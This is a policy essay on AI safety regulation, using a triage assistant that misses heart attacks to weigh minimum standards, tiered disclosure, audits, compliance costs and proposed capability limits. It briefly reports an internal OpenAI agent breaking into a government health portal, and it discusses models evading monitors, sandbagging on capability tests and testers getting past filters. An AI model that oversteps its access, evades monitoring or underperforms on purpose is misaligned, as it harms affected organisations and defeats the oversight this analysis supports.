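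In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer questions another assumption, that the software firm can make up for anything the developer leaves out if it spends enough. Laufer's example is a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. It can test its product on clinical notes, but it can't easily find flaws inherited from the general model. If only the developer can fix a flaw, a strict rule for the software firm may force the firm to drop out. A developer that wanted to keep the revenue would then have to fix the flaw. But the developer has this incentive only if somebody finds the flaw and the rule covers it.

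The game has only one developer. Laufer and colleagues think competition might reduce the harm from weak rules, because the triage firm could leave a developer that had stopped contributing. This seems right if the firm can tell which developers have cut back. If it can't, it may choose the cheapest, and competition could encourage developers to cut safety work further.

Developers also race each other to release new AI systems. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes models of this race, in which companies may skip precautions to win. In these models, punishing unsafe companies sometimes slowed them down, but in other conditions it reduced innovation through overregulation. Rewarding safe companies sped up development while keeping it safe in several scenarios. A developer that supplies more safety may lose time as well as money, and the two-company game leaves out the lost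 time.

The game leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, which is its most important omission for the patient. The payoffs include only what buyers pay, so a rule that is best for the two companies may still be too weak for everyone else. If each unit of safety is worth 1 to buyers and another 0.5 to third parties, the floors that are best for everyone together are 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the software firm, and each company earns 0.1875, the same as with no rule. If safety is worth as much to third parties as to buyers, the best floors are 1 and 2, and the companies earn nothing.

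Companies may sincerely support a modest safety rule and oppose a stricter one that would be better for society. Their support for a rule is evidence that they can accept it, but is a poor guide to whether the rule is strict enough to protect third parties.

### Minimum standards in other markets

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) examines minimum quality standards in markets such as medicine, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad will pay only what average quality is worth. The best sellers may find this price too low and leave, which lowers the average and drives out the next best.

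In an invented example, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers value a product at its quality, and each product costs 60% of that value to make. Every product is therefore worth making. But if all sellers took part, buyers would pay the average of 50, and any seller with quality above 83 would lose money and leave. The average would then fall to about 42, more sellers would leave, and eventually nobody would sell anything.

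Suppose the government bans products with a quality below 20, which excludes a fifth of the sellers. The average quality among the remaining sellers is 60, which is just enough to cover the cost of even the best product, so they all stay and the market survives.

A floor of 50 would also keep the market operating, but it would exclude sellers between 20 and 50 whose products were worth more than they cost. The total benefit would be about 22% lower than with a floor of 20. Leland warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard might set it too high or too low, and he thought too high was somewhat more likely. A high standard keeps out competitors, so the established companies can charge more.

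A minimum standard can also affect companies that already exceed it. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, analysed rivals that choose both quality and price. Suppose one developer sells a very safe model at a high price and another sells a less safe one cheaply. A minimum standard forces the second developer to improve its model, which makes the two models more alike and increases price competition. The first developer then makes its model even safer to escape some of that competition. Ronnen found that a well-chosen standard makes society better off even if third parties gain nothing, and that the case for one is stronger when the product, such as safety equipment, also benefits people other than the buyer.

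This is consistent with Laufer and colleagues' work because the companies have different relationships. Ronnen's companies are rivals, so when one improves, the other has a reason to improve too. In Laufer and colleagues' case, the developer and the software firm are partners in one product, so one can save money by leaving the work to the other. A minimum safety rule for triage assistants could have both effects at once, pushing the best software firms to improve while leading the developer that supplies them all to do less.

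Ronnen's result also depends on how rivals compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, studied companies that first invest in quality and then choose how much to sell, rather than what price to charge. In that case, a mild quality floor always makes society worse off. Pezzino similarly found that with three such companies, a floor raised average quality but reduced total welfare if all three were domestic, though the result could reverse if foreign companies entered.

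It isn't obvious whether Ronnen's or Valletti's theory fits AI better. Developers publish prices and change them often, which resembles Ronnen's market. But a developer that is short of computing power can't serve everyone who wants its model at the current price, which is closer to Valletti's. Neither theory includes patients harmed by mistakes, so a minimum standard that reduces welfare in Valletti's analysis might still be worthwhile in medicine.

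Another, more general reason to expect too little quality without a rule is that a company tends to choose quality to suit the customer who is only just willing to buy, instead of the average customer (*A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, 2011). A developer might lose very few sales if it neglected a rare but serious medical error, because the customers it is trying hardest to win may care mostly about price.

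### When a floor drives out small sellers

In the example based on Leland's argument, the minimum standard removes the worst products. A real rule can remove the smallest companies instead, because compliance costs more per customer for a small firm. Suppose a required safety test costs $30,000 a year and a triage firm makes $2,000 a year from each clinic before paying for the test. A firm with 15 clinics breaks even, but one with ten has to raise its prices, merge with another firm or close, even if its assistant is the best on the market.

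The clinics that remain customers may get a safer product but pay more for it, because fewer firms are competing for them. Clinics that can't afford the new price may go back to having no assistant, which could be better or worse for patients depending on how well nurses manage without one. In the two-company game, a weak floor can also drive a firm out. Under the 0.49 rule, the software firm earns only 0.0049, so an extra paperwork cost above that amount would make it leave.

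Child care is one of the better tests of minimum standards, because parents can't easily judge the quality of care and many providers are small. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao compared American states over time as their rules changed. Tighter rules raised the quality of care, especially in richer areas, but reduced the number of child care centres, especially in poorer ones.

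These results support both the claim that minimum standards raise quality and the concern that they drive out sellers. They can't show whether a weak rule for software firms would lead AI developers to do less safety work, because child care centres don't build their services on another company's product. A direct test would need records of how much safety work developers did for regulated and unregulated uses, before and after a rule took effect, and few developers currently publish enough for that comparison.

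## What a common minimum should contain, and the case against one

People who want common rules for AI developers often call such rules fair, but they mean two different things. Some mean that competing developers should face the same terms, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Others mean that the companies that profit from a model should carry a reasonable share of its risks and tell the people exposed to those risks what they know.

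### Two kinds of fairness

A common minimum often helps both candid developers and deployers. If every developer had to publish how often its model underestimates the urgency of a heart attack, a candid developer would no longer look worse just because its rivals disclosed nothing, and a firm choosing a model for triage could compare them all.

Fair competition and the protection of third parties conflict over small developers, because the same compulsory test costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue. A government might exempt small developers for this reason, but the exemption would not help a patient if an exempt model missed their heart attack.

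They also conflict over who does the work. A law could require only that every developer publish a 300-page report. This would put developers on equal terms, but the clinic would have to find the warning on page 180, and a court might blame the clinic if it didn't. A fairer division of the work might require different things of different developers. One that sells to hospitals might have to test for medical errors, while a rival that sells mainly to game studios would not, even though the two compete for other customers.

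### A short label

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes a short fact sheet that a developer could link to from its terms of service. It would give the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters and links to the company's terms. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks. The developer would have to update the sheet if it knew that something important had changed or was wrong. Only companies that train base models would have to publish one.

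The triage firm could read this in a minute but wouldn't learn much. Developers covered by the American state laws already have to publish the release date and languages. The benchmark scores would be the most useful item, but Perault is only tentative about requiring them. A good score on a general medical exam also wouldn't show the firm how the model handles chest pain.

The one-page label is a better format than its proposed contents suggest. Restaurant customers in Los Angeles seem to have responded to a grade in the window, although the inspectors' full reports would have told them more. One page has room for a few error rates, the version the developer tested and an address for reporting faults.

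### Different files for different readers

Tiered disclosure gives each group of readers its own document: a summary for the public, a fuller file for customers and a confidential file for regulators. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, has a useful table for planning this, which rates eight kinds of company report by how much six audiences use them. System cards and incident reports are among the main documents for business customers, while filings for investors are of limited use to them. The table has no column for patients. The closest is "stakeholders", such as civil society groups and labour, and incident reports are rated as being of limited use to them.

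The recommendations mainly concern financial and other public reports and create no new requirements. (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded Partnership on AI.) But the recommendations rely on a principle that would also suit a customer file: a company should disclose information if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. Under this principle, a developer should tell a clinic how often its model misses heart attacks, but probably wouldn't need to tell an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard formats and a predictable schedule, which would let the triage firm compare two developers' files line by line.

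Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply tiers to models that developers use for their own research and operations. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions:

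1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a related proposal in October. It would give the US government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

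Internal models can affect outsiders, as when an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Regular reports might have led somebody to question how OpenAI was supervising such agents, but they would have been a poor way to warn Services Australia. If OpenAI had filed a report on June 18, the day before the break-in, the next would have been due on September 16, six days after OpenAI's very late email to Services Australia. The report would also have gone to the wrong people. A common minimum therefore needs a separate duty to contact affected organisations within a few days.

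The plan by Charnock and colleagues isn't about products, so it doesn't give the clinic or the triage firm a file of its own. A customer tier would have to add that file, with results for different patient groups, filter error rates, known faults, recent changes and retirement dates. The firm would also need permission to pass the file on to the clinic.

### Safety standards with audits

The third design sets a limit on how badly a product may perform and has auditors check that companies respect it. The closest American example is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.)

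According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to standards that include independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to systems. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. Basu (2026) is more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair as long as a company can ignore the accord without penalty.

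The table compares what each design would have changed in the case of the missed heart attack.

| Design | Triage firm | Clinic | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perault's label | Has basic facts and perhaps some general test scores in one place | Has the same facts, if it knows which model it is using | Almost no change |
| Tiered disclosure with a customer file | Learns of the weakness before choosing the model | Learns of it if the firm may share the file | Safer if the firm or clinic acts on the file |
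| Safety standard with audits | Can't sell the assistant until it meets the limit | Has fewer products to choose from, probably at higher prices | Safer without having to know that the assistant exists |

An invented example roughly illustrates the possible effects. Clinics receive 10,000 calls a year from people having heart attacks. Half the calls go through a model that misses 5% of heart attacks and half through one that misses 1%, so together the models miss 300. A label without error rates leaves that total unchanged. If half of the worse model's users switch to the better one after reading a customer file, the total falls to 200. If a standard instead limits the miss rate to 2% and the worse model improves just enough to meet it, the total falls to 150.

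The standard could also do less good than the file. Suppose the developer of the worse model leaves the market, and the clinics that used it can't afford the better model, so they go back to nurses who miss 4% of heart attacks. The total would then be 250. A standard makes most sense where a mistake can kill, somebody can measure the mistakes, and the alternative to the product is no better than the limit. It should bind both the developer and the triage firm, because a weak rule for the firm alone can lead the developer to do less.

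### Cost to small firms

Perault argues that disclosure rules hurt startups most. Because a company may face penalties for an incomplete or inaccurate disclosure, it has to spend money checking every statement. A large company can give this work to its lawyers, but a startup may not have any. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a direct interest in keeping their costs down. It has also invested in large developers, including OpenAI and Mistral.

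There are few good figures on compliance costs. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost alone would be at least 19% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €1 million, and about 0.3% or less for one with €100 million.

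These estimates are old, and they cover finished products such as the triage assistant rather than the training of general-purpose models. A firm that already makes medical devices will usually have a quality system. Charnock and colleagues give no estimate for disclosures about internal models, but they expect most of the cost to come from setting up the process, because large developers already produce much of the material.

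The objection is strong against rules that require expensive tests from every small seller. It is much weaker against disclosure duties for large developers, because most startups build on other companies' models and would receive the information. The triage firm is the kind of company Perault wants to protect, and a file from its supplier could save it weeks of testing. Legislators can also limit the penalty for honest mistakes, as California's SB 53 does by excusing false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

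### Attackers and competitors

Developers worry that disclosure will help people attack their models. Charnock and colleagues share some of this concern. They say that describing how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing its monitoring system could. They suggest that developers share such details only with regulators and trusted evaluators, and note that a misaligned model could also use them to evade its monitors.

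Confidential disclosure can improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters after the companies gave them access to non-public versions, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. But a regulator that holds detailed files on every developer's defences would be an attractive target for spies. It should probably inspect the most dangerous details on the developer's premises instead of collecting copies.

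Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A developer that reveals how much computing power it gives to internal research might alert rivals to a coming model and lead them to speed up their own work, which would leave everyone worse off. Charnock and colleagues propose delays, rounded figures and confidential reports. None of these would hide a poor result from a regulator, and the developer may care more about doing that than about keeping secrets from rivals.

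Developers sometimes choose to publish commercially sensitive information. In November 2026, OpenAI released several years of data on how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company willing to publish this data would have trouble arguing that its error rate on heart attacks is too sensitive to share with hospitals.

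### Compelled speech

Perault also argues that many disclosure rules would violate the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most likely to uphold a requirement to disclose commercial information if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement isn't too burdensome.

Perault relies on two decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether children might see harmful material on their services. It held that the First Amendment can apply even when a company discloses information only to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies, because the law made them express views on disputed political subjects.

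These cases are a problem for some rules. A forecast of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe involves a lot of judgement, and under the *NetChoice* decision a court might still strike down a requirement to produce one even if the forecast is kept confidential. The number of heart attacks a model missed in a specified test is much closer to a plain fact. A developer could still object that doctors disagree about how urgent some of the test cases were, so the government would need to choose the test carefully.

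The objection also applies less to safety standards, because a rule about how a product must perform mainly regulates conduct. If companies defeat disclosure rules in court, legislators may therefore turn to stricter rules, such as safety standards.

### Paperwork instead of safety

Companies can comply with a disclosure rule while revealing little. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce important events to investors. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Strauss and colleagues support disclosure and run a project devoted to it, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly it works.

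Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, opposes detailed new requirements on AI. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reports his view that existing rules, under which companies disclose whatever is important to investors, are enough. This approach avoids some pointless forms, but it lets companies be vaguer, and it was not meant to help clinics. Partnership on AI's *Companies are using AI more than ever* reviewed formal reports by 50 of the world's largest companies and concluded that the reports need to be more consistent and comparable.

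A rule can reduce empty paperwork by specifying the test, the patients and the unit of measurement. A developer would then have to report, for example, how many of 3,000 heart attacks its model missed, rather than state that it takes medical safety seriously. Developers could still train their models to do well on that test, so an outside body would have to replace the cases regularly and keep the new ones secret.

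### Rules that age quickly

The state laws decide which developers to cover partly by how much computing power they use for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that many laws assume developers will improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains by other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the same amount of computing power can produce models of very different ability, depending on which of these methods developers use.

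This is a good argument against relying on a fixed computing threshold, but a weaker one against rules about results, because a limit on missed heart attacks means the same thing however the developer trained the model. Strauss and colleagues similarly want disclosure to depend on consequences for a company's operations, customers or finances instead of technical thresholds. But rules about results often work only after somebody has noticed harm. A government may therefore also need a computing threshold to decide whom to watch, and an agency should be able to change it without waiting for a new law.

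### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Some people who want strict rules worry that weak rules will hinder stricter ones. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe. Dickens fears that politicians may pass a mild law and think they have dealt with the problem, and that companies forced to follow their own safety frameworks may write frameworks that commit them to nothing. Dickens still supports weak rules because they can expose dangerous behaviour and create institutions that stricter rules will need.

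Nobody knows which effect is larger. Dickens found examples of weak rules that led to stronger ones and of others that didn't. The best research Dickens found was a 1983 review of whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and its results were mixed. That situation is also very different from how legislatures work.

Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own list. Perault, by contrast, expects developers to compete by disclosing more than the law requires. The large falls in Mistral's and Meta's transparency scores give reason to doubt that competition will be enough, but IBM's rise shows that some companies will disclose more when their customers value disclosure. A law could reduce the risk by having an agency review the minimum every year and raise it to match what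 the better developers already do.

### One national rule or many

Perault warns that startups could face different rules in all 50 US states. Suppose a developer needs 500 hours to prepare documents for one state and 50 more for each additional state with slightly different requirements. It would then spend 600 hours on three states and 2,950 on all 50.

So far, the laws for the largest developers are much closer to the first case, because the three state laws are so alike that a developer can use most of the same documents for all of them. The laws on AI in healthcare and automated decisions vary more and apply to deployers and smaller firms, so Perault's concern is more serious there.

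A single national rule would be fairer to competing developers and cheaper to follow, but it could be less fair to patients if it replaced strong state laws with a weak federal one. State laws also let researchers compare places with and without a rule, as they did with data breach notices. A reasonable compromise would be a national form with standard definitions and tests, while states could still set stricter limits. A developer would then measure its error rate once and use the result everywhere.

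### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A government can require a foreign developer to follow its rules as a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. This works less well if the developer only publishes its model's weights. A triage firm in Chicago could download a Chinese model without buying anything from its developer, which might have no office, staff or money in the United States for a regulator to reach. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American.

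A government could instead apply the rule to the finished product. The triage firm would have to show that its assistant meets the limit whichever model it uses, which would protect the patient and treat American and foreign models alike. But the firm would have to do the testing that a cooperative developer would have done for it, and the foreign developer would contribute nothing. Perault's label would include the location of a developer's headquarters. That might help a buyer guess whether it could enforce a contract, but it is a poor substitute for a test result.

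Cloud companies and websites that host models could refuse to list a model as suitable for business use unless it came with a completed file, or display a plain notice that the developer had supplied none. Such a notice would be a light burden for a small research group, and the triage firm would at least know how much work it was taking on. The notice would not cover copies on other sites.

### The developers' own proposals

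Some of the largest AI developers now ask for common limits, even though they compete with one another. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

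*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles in OpenAI's proposal: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the rules to be common so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

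OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure. A model reads a text and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next piece, called a token. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

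Mowshowitz likes the measure but points out that developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. For example, suppose two models give the same sentence the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −12. If one model divides the sentence into ten tokens, its perplexity is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the other divides it into eight, its perplexity is e^1.5, or about 4.5, although it predicted the sentence equally well. Developers could correct for the difference in tokens by measuring loss per character on the same secret texts.

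Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article on the reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

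Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

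Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but harder to take. A developer can manipulate its model's loss, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on Kaplan's measures. Tracking both loss and Kaplan's measures would make cheating harder, because a large gap between them would be suspicious.

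The exchange is fairly good evidence that two leading competitors want some common rules, because both published figures that companies usually keep secret. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit, because a limit is much easier to support before anybody has chosen the number. Each company also knows its own position on every proposed measure and has a reason to prefer one that leaves it room to grow.

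Even a successful agreement would do little for the clinic. A model far below any limit on superintelligence could still give a nurse advice that a patient having a heart attack can wait until next week. The developers are negotiating over how powerful their models may become, and neither company's proposal would require them to tell customers how often those models are wrong.
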